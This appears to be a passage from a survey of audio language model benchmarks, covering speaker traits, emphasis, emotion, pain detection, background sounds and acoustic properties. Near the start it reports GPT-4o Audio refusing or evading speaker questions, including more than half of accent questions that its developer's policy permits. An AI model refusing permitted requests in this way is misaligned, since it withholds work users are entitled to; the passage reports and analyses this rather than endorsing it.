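Some commercial models are trained to avoid these answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes inferences that sound can't support from those it plausibly can. GPT-4o should refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence, but it may say that someone sounds British. OpenAI also trained it not to identify people by their voices, and reported that correct behaviour on such requests rose from 83% to 98%. The model may still identify a famous quotation as Abraham Lincoln's, whoever reads it aloud. According to *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), the restricted inferences include gender, although a voice usually reveals it.

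Since a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, this training lowers scores on speaker tasks whatever the model can hear. HearSay lists refusals separately, which makes it possible to calculate GPT-4o Audio's accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse:

| Trait | Refused (%) | Correct, all questions (%) | Correct, excluding refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 63.4 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| Age | 25.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
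| Accent | 54.4 | 6.5 | 14.2 |

The figures in the last column are still far too low, because a model that answered the remaining sex questions at random would get about half of them right. Most likely, many replies were evasive without counting as refusals, for example a remark that voices vary. Deciding what counts as a refusal is a judgment that researchers often leave to another language model, as in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*. GPT-4o Audio also refused more than half of the accent questions, although OpenAI's policy allows it to answer them.

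The wording of the request matters too. Thebaud and colleagues told models to list characteristics such as gender and accent before comparing two voices. GPT-4o Audio named the speaker's sex in 99.4% of its replies and was right 97.3% of the time. It failed to give a usable comparison in only 0.05% of cases. So the 4.3% in HearSay reflects how the model responds to a direct personal question and isn't evidence that it confuses men with women.

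Studies that avoid counting refusals as errors can distort the result in other ways:

- Leaving refusals out can flatter a model that answers only easy questions. Thebaud and colleagues do this but publish the failure rate, which was 76.2% for Audio Flamingo 3, so its error rate describes less than a quarter of the pairs.
- Asking for a best guess, as in *AHELM*, may reduce refusals, but it also makes the request less like a real user's.

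Google's models refused less often on these traits. In HearSay, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1.2% of the questions about sex, 0.6% about accent and none about age, so its 38.6% on age reflects wrong answers rather than refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 61.1% of the questions about income but only 1.6% about sex. These rates apply only to the versions tested and would have to be measured again for newer models.

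Researchers also disagree about whether a model should answer questions about a speaker. *HearSay* treats accurate guesses as a privacy leak, so a high score on its benchmark is a bad result. In *AHELM*'s test of job stereotypes, "unclear" is the correct answer. To do well on every test of this kind, a developer has to decide when a model should use what it hears.

### Following voices through a conversation

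In phone calls and meetings, a model must also remember which voice said what. *MSU-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues) tests this with 25 tasks on clips of 60 to 120 seconds, each with at least two speakers. The recordings are in English and Chinese and include phone calls, meetings, conversations at home and film scenes. Software separated the speakers, transcribed their speech and tagged traits such as sex and accent. The language model DeepSeek V3 then wrote questions and answers, which the researchers checked by hand.

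The questions are open-ended because Wang, Sun and colleagues found that answer options could give models extra clues. A grading prompt scores each answer for relevance, accuracy and sound causal reasoning. Answers to questions that involve no cause get full marks for causal reasoning, so a wrong answer may still earn points and there is no simple chance level. The table gives scores out of 1.

| Model | Telling speakers apart and counting them | Sex, age, accent and language | Transcript with speakers | All tasks |
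|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Even the best model scored only 0.44 on writing a transcript that assigns each line to the right speaker. Distant microphones and overlapping speech, rather than confusion between voices, probably caused some of those errors. The higher trait scores include language identification, which is possible from the words alone. These scores also depend on the automatic tagger, since a model that identifies an accent correctly loses points if the tag is wrong.

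MSU-Bench examined 200 wrong answers each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-Audio. It attributed 56% of Gemini's errors to perception and 37% to reasoning. For Kimi-Audio, it attributed 38% to perception, and in another 48% the grader couldn't extract a usable reply. Refusals accounted for 0.5% of Kimi-Audio's errors and none of Gemini's.

*PALM-Bench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can follow one particular person. The researchers gave names to 27 speakers and joined recordings of one to four voices, with half a second of silence between voices. The model must, for example, say whether Amy is present or summarise what she said. For clips without the named person, the researchers used speaker-recognition software to choose voices at four levels of similarity to that person's, so that a model couldn't always answer from the speaker's sex alone.

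In the basic condition the model gets Amy's name but no information about her voice. Qwen3-Omni's score of 3.3% for detecting people among four voices is therefore no evidence of poor hearing. In a published example, the sensible reply that it couldn't determine who was present counted as wrong. The results with a written description of the voice, such as "a clear, bright female voice", are more informative:

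| Qwen3-Omni with a description | 1 voice | 2 voices | 3 voices | 4 voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person present? (F1, %) | 36.5 | 57.1 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Summary of what the person said (%) | 52.9 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |

The rising scores in the first row may not mean that crowded clips are easier. If half of the named people are present and F1 is calculated on "yes" answers, a model that always answers yes scores 67%. The falling scores in the second row are better evidence that crowded clips are harder. In one example, Amy recommends reading plays and another speaker wants to relax by the sea, but the model attributed both statements to Amy.

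Poor descriptions may explain some of the failures. Qwen3-Omni itself generated the descriptions, and one gives a woman's voice a pitch of 110 to 140 hertz, which is typical of men. Training on the 27 voices helped far more than describing them. With four voices, Qwen2-Audio's summary score rose from 17.9% to 71.4% after the researchers retrained the whole model on clips with several speakers. The test used new clips of the same people, so the model had learned these voices and might not recognise a stranger from a description or a single sample.

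## Recognising emotion and emphasis

A speaker's age and sex stay the same throughout a phone call, but emotion can change from one sentence to the next, and emphasis from one word to the next. Four properties of speech carry both: pitch, loudness, timing (how long each sound lasts and where the pauses fall) and voice quality (whether the voice is breathy, creaky or tense). Speakers usually stress a word by saying it higher, louder and for longer than the words around it, according to *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of software that rates synthetic speech. Intonation involves only pitch, which typically rises for a question and falls for a statement. Emotion affects a longer stretch of speech and can change all four properties. One loud word may therefore be emphasis or irritation, and knowing how the person normally sounds helps to tell which.

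Moving the stress can change what a sentence implies without changing a word. Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025), in *StressTest*, a benchmark for emphasis, give the example "I didn't say she stole the money":

| Stressed word | What the speaker implies |
|---|---|
| I | Somebody else said it. |
| say | I may have hinted at it. |
| she | Somebody else stole it. |
| stole | She took it, but perhaps with permission. |
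| money | She stole something else. |

### Finding the stressed word

For StressTest, fluent English speakers wrote sentences that make sense with at least two stress patterns, and a professional actor recorded the different versions. In the main task, a model gets one recording and chooses between two interpretations, so guessing scores 50%. In a second task, it also gets the correct transcript and must list the stressed words. Yosha and colleagues score these lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed words that the actor stressed) and recall (the share of stressed words that the model listed).

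| System | Evidence | Intended meaning (%) | Stressed words (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | recording | 92.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | transcript with the stressed words marked correctly | 86.2 | – |
| WhiStress and GPT-4o | recording | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | recording | 77.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | recording | 68.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | recording | 64.6 | 46.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | recording | 56.8 | 38.7 |
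| Qwen2-Audio | recording | 53.2 | 33.1 |

The human score comes from a sample of 100 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro found three quarters of the stressed words, but nearly two thirds of the words it listed weren't stressed. GPT-4o Audio also listed too many unstressed words. A model that lists too many words may include both of the words that separate the two interpretations, in which case the list doesn't help it choose between them.

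Apart from a model that the researchers trained for the task, the strongest system that worked from the recordings was a cascade in which WhiStress, a speech recogniser that also marks stressed words, passes its transcript to GPT-4o. Errors in detecting stress had little effect on the cascade's score, since GPT-4o did only 2.8 points better with perfect marks.

Failure to detect stress also can't explain all the low scores. Qwen2-Audio's language model is Qwen-7B, whose chat version scored only 61.4% when it read a transcript with the stressed words correctly marked. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.2% from the recording, so even perfect detection might have added only about eight points. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones with stronger language models should at least reason better about what the stress implies.

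Yosha and colleagues repeated the test with existing recordings of two men and two women, for which annotators worked out the intended meaning afterwards. People scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.7%, so the results don't depend entirely on one actor's style.

Most sentences are less ambiguous than these, and the words predict much of the emphasis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, measured how much in English audiobooks, where software had labelled every word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent from its pitch, energy and length. Giving each word its most common label from the training data was right 62.0% of the time, and the best text model reached 68.8%. A classifier using vectors from Whisper's audio encoder reached 84.7%.

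The text models probably can't improve much, because emphasis depends partly on the reader. When two people read the same passage aloud, the emphasis labels for their readings matched on only 63.8% of words. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reran the labelling software with slightly different word boundaries, it reproduced 91.4% of the original labels, which is a rough upper limit for any system on this test.

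Qwen2-Audio was also asked to label the prominence of every word. It got 39.2% right with the recording and 43.1% without it, while always answering "not prominent" would have scored 48.0%. A chat model may struggle to return dozens of labels in the right order, so the low score may reflect the output format as much as what the model hears. The encoder is a less likely cause, since Qwen2-Audio also uses a Whisper encoder.

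### Questions and sarcasm

Intonation can turn "You're coming tomorrow" into a question. To measure how well models use this cue, Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, compared three conditions. The model got the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a written note that stated the correct answer. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the recording delivers:

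$$\text{share used} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 10% of spoken questions from the transcript, 90% with the note and 40% from the recording. The recording raises its score by 30 percentage points, which is 37.5% of the 80-point gain from the note. The researchers applied the same method to emotion, using two collections in which speakers say matching sentences in different emotions.

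| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi4-MM | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | – | 59% |

DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording unless the written note was there. The other three models' scores are harder to interpret because the first column counts only the questions a model recognised, so a model that called every recording a question would get full marks. The emotion columns don't have this problem because they average over four emotions. Audio Flamingo 3 used almost all the available information on CREMA-D but less than half on the other collection, so a good score on CREMA-D is limited evidence about other recordings. DeSTA2.5-Audio has no CREMA-D score because its training data included that collection.

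Sarcasm is harder to recognise because no single intonation marks it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. When Qwen3-Omni was given the English recordings as well as the transcripts, it missed fewer sarcastic lines (a drop equal to 7.5% of all clips) but wrongly flagged more sincere ones (a rise equal to 9.8%). Its accuracy therefore fell by about 2.3 points. Its F1 still rose by 2.7, because F1 doesn't count correctly recognised sincere lines. In Chinese, the drop was 9.7% and the rise was 8.6%, so accuracy improved by about one point.

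Chen and colleagues then examined how the clips wrongly flagged as sarcastic sounded. In English, sarcastic lines tended to be longer and lower in pitch, with louder peaks. In Chinese, they had longer pauses and more rises and falls. The sincere lines that the models flagged had raised pitch and irregular pauses in both languages, but overall they sounded much more like other sincere lines than like sarcasm. To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, the researchers changed only those two properties in sincere clips that the models had classified correctly. The models then called up to 60% of them sarcastic. The same changes also misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These models respond to the voice, but they seem to treat any lively delivery as sarcasm when the words sound plain.

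A classifier built for the task does somewhat better than guessing. *ProSarc* (2026) describes one that uses only audio and reached an F1 of 75.3% on the sitcom clips. If that score is for the sarcastic class, always answering "sarcastic" would score about 67%. Listeners who reviewed the 50 clips on which ProSarc was least certain found that 24% needed the picture as well, so no audio system could be expected to get all 50 right.

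### Seven emotions with the same script

*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of emotion recognition. Each speaker performed a short script in three assigned emotions. The scripts were computer-generated to suit all three, so the words should provide little evidence of the intended emotion. One reviewer then removed clips with poor audio or an unconvincing performance. The benchmark has 280 English clips, averaging about 30 seconds, with 40 for each of seven labels: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad and surprised. Because the labels are balanced, random guessing and always giving the same answer both score 14.3%.

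| System | Accuracy (%) | Neutral clips recognised (%) | Fearful clips recognised (%) | Answers that were "neutral" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 75.0 | 32.5 | 36.8 |
| Hume's prosody service | 38.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 37.9 | 65.0 | 17.5 | 41.8 |
| Voxtral Small | 34.3 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Inworld's voice profile | 28.6 | 97.5 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 27.9 | 87.5 | 10.0 | 69.6 |

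The six systems averaged 35.1%. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.5 Flash's score is 38.6% to 50.1%, so its lead over the next two systems is uncertain.

Most errors came from answering "neutral" too often. Across all systems, 76.2% of neutral clips got this answer, but so did about 40% of the emotional ones. The difference shows that the systems pick up some emotion. They answered "fearful" only 46 times in 1,679 answers, and 36 of those were right, but they missed 85% of the fearful clips. For an emergency line, those misses would matter more than the average score.

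Debaupte and colleagues also grouped the labels into positive, neutral and negative, leaving out surprise. The average score rose to 49.2%, and the best was 66.2%. They take this as a sign that these broad groups are easier to recognise than exact emotions. The evidence is weak, because 160 of the remaining 240 clips are negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would score 66.7%.

Hume and Inworld sell services that analyse speech, but neither beat the best general model. The comparison may be slightly unfair to them, since the researchers had to translate each service's own labels into the benchmark's seven, turning "anxiety" into "fearful", for example. *MERaLiON-SER* (2025) argues that specialised emotion recognisers are still necessary because general audio models put transcription first. VocalAffectBench doesn't refute this, but it shows that a specialised product isn't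 necessarily better.

The benchmark has no human score. Listeners often miss the intended emotion in acted speech, as they did in CREMA-D, so 44.3% may not be far below human accuracy. The reviewer's filtering should make these clips clearer, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Acted, synthetic and spontaneous speech

Actors often exaggerate emotion, which makes it easier to identify than in spontaneous speech, as *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* notes about its own acted material. The words can also make a test easier by revealing the emotion. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on several kinds of speech, giving it either the transcript alone or the transcript and the recording. The ranges below cover two prompts.

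| Collection | Kind of speech | Options | Transcript only (%) | Transcript and recording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | scripted lines written to express an emotion | 6 | 81–85 | 87–91 |
| MELD | dialogue from *Friends* | 7 | 60–61 | 54–58 |

The high scores on the scripted lines come mostly from the words. eNTERFACE'05 uses a fixed set of sentences, and a simple classifier that read only the text identified every emotion correctly. Jing and Laban also trained small classifiers on measurements of the words and voice, and the best was 96% accurate. Because the sentences themselves reveal the emotion, that accuracy does not prove that specialised classifiers hear emotion better.

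On MELD's television dialogue, adding the recording to the transcript lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. MELD's labels may partly reflect the video, but the model matched them better from the transcript alone, which suggests that it used the voice badly. Jing and Laban's third collection, CMU-MOSEI, contains unscripted opinion videos in which speakers often state their feelings. From the transcripts alone, gpt-audio-1.5 chose the correct emotion from six options 54% of the time, excluding the roughly one in seven responses that were unusable.

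Specialised systems also do worse on natural speech. ProSarc's F1 fell from 75.3% on sitcoms to 62.9% on podcasts. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tested methods that adjust a trained classifier to new recordings without new labels. They hardly helped when the classifier moved from acted to natural emotion, and the paper suggests that the difference between the two may be too irregular for a uniform correction. Neutral and weak emotions also dominate everyday recordings (*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, 2026), which inflates the score of a model that defaults to "neutral".

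Synthetic speech can also convey a much milder emotion than requested. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) told a speech generator to sound "strongly frustrated and impatient". Ten listeners judged 15-second excerpts and called 56% of the frustrated versions frustrated, along with 25% of the calm ones. The listeners were right 65.3% of the time, while eight audio language models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts. None of the models labelled more than 4% of either the frustrated or the calm versions frustrated.

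The same models could recognise strong emotion. When actors spoke neutral sentences in intense anger, seven of the eight models detected it in 73% to 100% of clips. In the full set of recordings, the models also reported frustration in 40% to 75% of clips when the wording was frustrated. On the synthetic voices, a specialised emotion recogniser that rates how excited a voice sounds rated the frustrated version higher in 76% of pairs, but another that names an emotion labelled 82% of the frustrated clips neutral. A score on acted anger is therefore a poor guide to whether a phone agent would notice a mildly annoyed customer, and even a specialised classifier may miss the annoyance.

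### Pain in the voice

Recordings of volunteers holding a hand in ice water are another kind of test material, in which the discomfort is real even though the sentences are scripted. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used 4,658 recordings of 51 people who had a hand in water at 0 to 4 °C or in warm water. The speakers read neutral sentences and also said their pain rating aloud. Ratings of 1 to 3 counted as no pain and higher ratings as pain. The neutral sentences test whether a model can detect pain from the voice alone, while the spoken ratings also state it in words.

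Li and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-realtime. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on pain and pain-free clips, which is 50% for guessing. The models scored between 89.1% and 99.7% on the spoken ratings, but only between 48.1% and 50.2% on the neutral sentences. Dividing pain into three levels gave the same pattern.

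The near-identical scores on the neutral sentences hide opposite behaviour. Most models answered "no pain" almost every time. By contrast, gpt-realtime reported pain in 85.0% of the pain-free clips. Its balanced accuracy was 49.6%, and balanced accuracy is defined as

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{hit rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

gpt-realtime's hit rate, the share of pain clips that it recognised, must therefore have been about 84%. It reported pain equally often whether or not the speaker was in pain. On a test with only pain clips, it would have looked excellent, and the other models would have seemed unable to recognise pain. In a clinic, gpt-realtime would raise false alarms for most patients who were not in pain, while the other models would miss nearly everyone who was.

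The false alarms also show that gpt-realtime was responding to the sound, since it reported pain for only 6.3% of the sentences when given the transcripts alone. But whatever in the recordings made it answer "pain" did not distinguish speakers with a cold hand from those with a warm one. It may have been the flat way people read test sentences, though the study doesn't identify the cause. A large change in a model's answers when it gets a recording therefore doesn't prove that it recognises the cue in question.

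Giving the models clips to compare barely helped. Li and colleagues played two clips of the same person reading the same sentence and asked which one was recorded in pain. They presented each pair in both orders, so gpt-realtime scored 50% by choosing the second clip all 208 times. In another test, the models were first given 20 labelled clips of the same speaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from almost never reporting pain to reporting it 66% of the time, but it did so equally often for clips recorded with and without pain.

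To find where the information is lost, the researchers first checked whether the recordings contained it. Of 88 acoustic measurements, 34 varied with a speaker's pain, and loudness had one of the strongest associations. A conventional classifier using all the measurements reached 65.7%, well above the audio language models but low enough to show that the signal is faint. There is no score for how well people recognise pain in these clips.

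The second step was to train probes on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and test them on ten new speakers. A linear probe reached 68.8% accuracy and a more complex one 74.1%, both on vectors from the first block of the audio encoder. For the neutral sentences, accuracy declined through the rest of the encoder and the language model. For the spoken ratings, it rose to near the maximum inside the encoder and stayed there. The model therefore kept what the speaker said about the pain but gradually lost information about how the pain sounded in the voice. Kimi-Audio, another open model, showed the same pattern.

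The researchers then tested whether models can hear the relevant cues at all. They made pairs of clips from the same recording, greatly raising one property in one clip and greatly lowering it in the other, and asked the models which clip was higher in that property. Guessing would score 50%.

| Listener | Pitch (%) | Loudness (%) | Balance of high and low frequencies (%) | Variation in pitch (%) | Variation in loudness (%) |
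|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 96 | 93 | 87 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83 | 95 | 91 | 51 | 36 |
| gpt-realtime | 57 | 54 | 56 | 52 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 49 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni noticed most of the exaggerated changes but still couldn't recognise pain. The researchers made these changes far larger than the ones pain naturally causes, so the two models may be unable to hear the natural ones. Weaker models missed even the exaggerated changes.

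In the last step, Li and colleagues wrote selected measurements into the prompt, with an explanation of each. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared two clips of the same speaker, its score rose from 52.4% to 82.2%, and it reached 89.4% when it got the measurements without the recordings. The model could therefore infer pain from loudness and pitch when it had them as numbers, and the recordings seem to have lowered its score. With only one clip, the measurements didn't meaningfully improve the score. A loudness value means little without the speaker's usual loudness, which a nurse on a first call with a patient wouldn't know either.

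## Recognising noise, rooms and basic sound properties

The surroundings in a recording affect how a voice sounds, and they can also matter in themselves. For example, a phone agent that hears a beeping medical monitor should put a disconnection on hold. Some researchers ask models about the surroundings, such as the place or the sounds behind the speech. Others test the simpler properties that listeners use to work these things out, including pitch, loudness, speed and echo.

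### Speech and surroundings in one recording

Yin and Choi (2025), in *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?*, mixed clean sentences from VCTK with background recordings from homes, restaurants, city centres, grocery stores, metro stations and residential areas. Their benchmark, SSEU-Bench, varies the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background. At 10 decibels (dB) the speech has ten times the power of the background, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the background has ten times the power of the speech. Models had to transcribe the words and name the place and the background sounds. The 18 types of background sound included alarm bells, running water, dogs and squeaking brakes.

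The table gives results for two open models, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2 mini, and for CLAP, a kind of model that learns to match recordings with written descriptions. Random guessing among the six places would score about 17%.

| Speech relative to background | Kimi-Audio, word error rate (%) | Kimi-Audio, place (%) | Step-Audio 2 mini, place (%) | CLAP, place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 1.7 | – | – | – |
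| +10 dB | 2.4 | 19.3 | 29.4 | 45.5 |
| 0 dB | 4.2 | 21.5 | 35.4 | 56.6 |
| −10 dB | 30.7 | 25.7 | 42.8 | 61.1 |
| Background only | – | 38.6 | 50.5 | 66.7 |

When the speech was clear, Kimi-Audio transcribed it almost perfectly but named the place little better than chance. Much of this pattern arises because loud speech hides quiet background sounds from any listener. As speech rose from −10 dB to +10 dB relative to the background, CLAP lost about 16 points and Step-Audio 2 mini lost 13. Faint speech is a better test because it hides very little. When speech was added at a tenth of the background's power, CLAP lost 5.6 points and Kimi-Audio lost 13, so Kimi-Audio may be responding to the words at the expense of everything else.

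CLAP's lead overstates how much better it recognises places. CLAP chose among the six place names, while the audio language models answered in their own words and a text model matched each answer to the most similar name. A sensible answer such as "street" could be matched to the wrong place.

On a real call, a model has to do all of these tasks at once. When Yin and Choi asked models to transcribe the speech and identify the place and background sounds in a single answer, the models tended to do some tasks at the expense of others. Step-Audio 2 mini's word error rate improved from 22.3% to 19.0%, but its accuracy on the place fell from 35.7% to 24.4%. Kimi-Audio's word error rate rose from 10.2% to 17.8%, while its scores on the place and background sounds improved slightly. Qwen2-Audio got worse at all three tasks. Step-Audio 2 mini's score on background sounds rose by about 4 points when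 it was instructed to work in steps and finish by checking that the place and the sounds fit together.

A model may also detect a sound without mentioning it. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) based its tests on the needs of deaf users and factory monitoring, where a description that leaves out a siren is useless. It placed environmental sounds under spoken dialogue to make 4,000 clips and had five models describe each one. Models that left out the background were then asked about it directly. They rarely mentioned the background unprompted and did much better when asked. In a sample of failures, 75% of the wrong descriptions covered the speech and ignored the background.

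The same thing happened with clips that contained no speech. Iyer and colleagues made environmental sounds louder, quieter or alternately louder and quieter, to imitate a source that approaches, recedes or moves back and forth. The right-hand column counts a clip as correct if either of the model's replies was right.

| Model | Movement in the open description (%) | Movement after a direct question (%) |
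|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.5 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini | 16.4 | 32.2 |
| DeSTA2 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 8.0 | 20.2 |

Random guessing among the three movements would be right 33% of the time, so only Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o clearly beat chance. Poor hearing doesn't fully explain the low scores. In about a quarter of the sampled errors, the model described the alternating pattern only as "volume changes", which is true of the recording but isn't a movement. A real approaching siren also changes in pitch and echo, but these clips changed only in loudness.

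All the models Iyer and colleagues tested are from 2024 or 2025, and their paper gives the Gemini version as 1.5 in one place and 2.5 in another. As a check, they also collected 20 natural recordings per task. The models recognised background sounds better in these recordings and movement worse, but 20 clips per task are too few to measure the difference precisely.

*SCENEBench* also includes 4,006 real recordings of coughs, cries, laughs, sneezes and yawns, with five answer options. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 91% to 98% of the clips for each of the first four sounds, but none of the 214 yawns. It would still score about 89% over all the clips, because so few are yawns. GPT-4o was more consistent, recognising 72% to 92% of the clips for each sound.

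### Twelve properties on their own

Naming a place or a movement takes several steps, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. SonicBench, the benchmark of 12 physical properties, removes most of those steps. Sun and colleagues tested 36 systems on its 2,400 two-option questions. For each property, 100 questions are about a single clip ("Is the sound high-pitched or low-pitched?") and 100 are comparisons of two clips.

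The researchers set the differences with reference to the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people can reliably detect.

| Property | Just-noticeable difference | Difference in SonicBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 10–20 hundredths of a semitone | 1 semitone |
| Loudness | 0.5–1 dB | at least 2–3 dB |
| Duration | 10–15% | 30–50% |

With margins this wide, an error means that the model either doesn't register an obvious change or can't use it.

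The margins work better for pairs than for single clips, which need an absolute cut-off. A clip counts as loud above −15 LUFS (a unit of average perceived loudness) and as fast above 100 beats per minute. Listeners can't work out these cut-offs from the clip, and people did clearly worse on the single-clip questions. The table compares people with Qwen3-Omni, the best model in the study.

| Property | People, two clips (%) | People, one clip (%) | Qwen3-Omni, two clips (%) | Qwen3-Omni, one clip (%) |
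|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 100 | 87 | 83 | 90 |
| Loudness | 97 | 77 | 80 | 70 |
| Duration | 100 | 83 | 73 | 80 |
| Speed (tempo) | 97 | 77 | 66 | 64 |
| Echo | 100 | 100 | 52 | 83 |
| Distance, near or far | 87 | 73 | 60 | 42 |
| Direction, front or back | 83 | 83 | 52 | 49 |
| Texture, such as rain or fire | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

Each human score comes from ten items judged by three people, so it could easily be off by ten points. Across all 12 properties, people scored 91% and Qwen3-Omni 72%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-Audio scored 67%, GPT-4o Audio 59% and Audio Flamingo 3 49%. About half of the systems scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The four lowest scored well below that level because they often did not give a valid option.

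People find it easier to compare two clips than to judge one, because the other clip gives them a reference. The models did not benefit from a second clip. Qwen3-Omni recognised echo in 83% of single clips but performed at chance when comparing two clips.

No model scored above 60% on distance, direction or how hard a musician struck a note. These were also the three hardest properties for people, who scored between 80% and 83% on them.

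Sun and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering helps. Of three models with an optional reasoning mode, only MiMo-Audio improved noticeably, from 59% to 64%. About two of those five points came from counting sounds, where the model without reasoning had chosen option A more than 90% of the time. But in one comparison of echo, MiMo-Audio answered correctly without reasoning, while in reasoning mode it wrote a false description of the two clips and then chose the wrong one.

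### What the encoders retain

The failures could begin in the audio encoder or later in the model. To find out, Sun and colleagues took the encoders from eight of the systems, froze their weights, and trained small linear probes on each encoder's output. They trained a separate probe for every property and question type, using 50 training clips and 50 test clips. Averaged over all the probes, every encoder reached at least 60%, while most of the complete models stayed near 50%.

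For Qwen2-Audio the contrast is stark on single clips and mostly disappears on pairs:

| Property | One clip, probe (%) | One clip, full model (%) | Two clips, probe (%) | Two clips, full model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 96 | 52 | 60 | 43 |
| Loudness | 82 | 47 | 66 | 49 |
| Duration | 100 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| Echo | 98 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Distance | 62 | 52 | 52 | 54 |

With 50 test clips, a single probe score has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the gap between the probe's 98% and the model's 50% is still conclusive. Qwen2-Audio's encoder retains information about whether a room echoes, but the rest of the model doesn't turn it into an answer. The probe had 50 labelled examples that the model never got, so part of the gap may reflect practice on the exact question.

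Sun and colleagues conclude from the weak results on pairs that encoders lack a way to compare two stretches of sound. The probe's design could also explain these results. The probe averages the encoder's vectors over the whole recording before classifying them, which discards most of the information about which clip came first, so a louder first clip looks much like a louder second clip. Results for Qwen3-Omni support this explanation. The full model scored 71% on pairs while the probe on its encoder scored 53%, so the encoder must have retained information that the probe couldn't use.

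### Properties that rise or fall

Listeners more often notice a change within one recording, such as a voice getting louder or a phone line deteriorating, than compare clips separated by silence. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested the ability to hear such changes in isolation, asking only whether a named property increases or decreases over time.

They started with 100 VCTK sentences and changed nine properties one at a time. Three belong to the voice (speed, pitch and volume), and six imitate the surroundings or the recording (background noise, echo, distortion, roughness, clarity and vibration). Each sentence has 24 versions per property, combining two directions, three strengths and four shapes of change, from a steady slope to a sudden jump. This gives 21,600 clips of about four seconds each. The changes are large. Volume moves by 12 dB from one end of a clip to the other at the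 weakest setting and by 36 dB at the strongest.

Six people averaged 94.4%, with 100% on volume and noise and 84.7% on pitch. Of the five models, Kimi-Audio did best with 51.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio 2 mini and Audio Flamingo 3 were all at about 50%, the chance level. Because of a sampling mistake in the human test, every sudden jump went down and every steady slope went up, so a very attentive listener might have learned the pattern. This is unlikely to explain the 43-point difference between the human average and the best model.

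Most of the models gave one answer almost regardless of the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "increase" 0.7% of the time and Step-Audio 2 mini 87% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash looked balanced overall, but it answered "increase" for 86% of the distortion clips and 2% of the echo clips. It gave nearly the same proportions for the original, unmodified sentences, so its answers depended more on the name of the property than on the sound.

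Ryu and Yanaka checked several other explanations:

- **The wording of the question.** Nine rephrasings for volume, pitch and speed, such as whether the speech "becomes faster or slower", left Kimi-Audio between 50.0% and 53.2%.
- **Lack of examples.** Four labelled clips in the prompt raised none of the three models tested above 52% on average.
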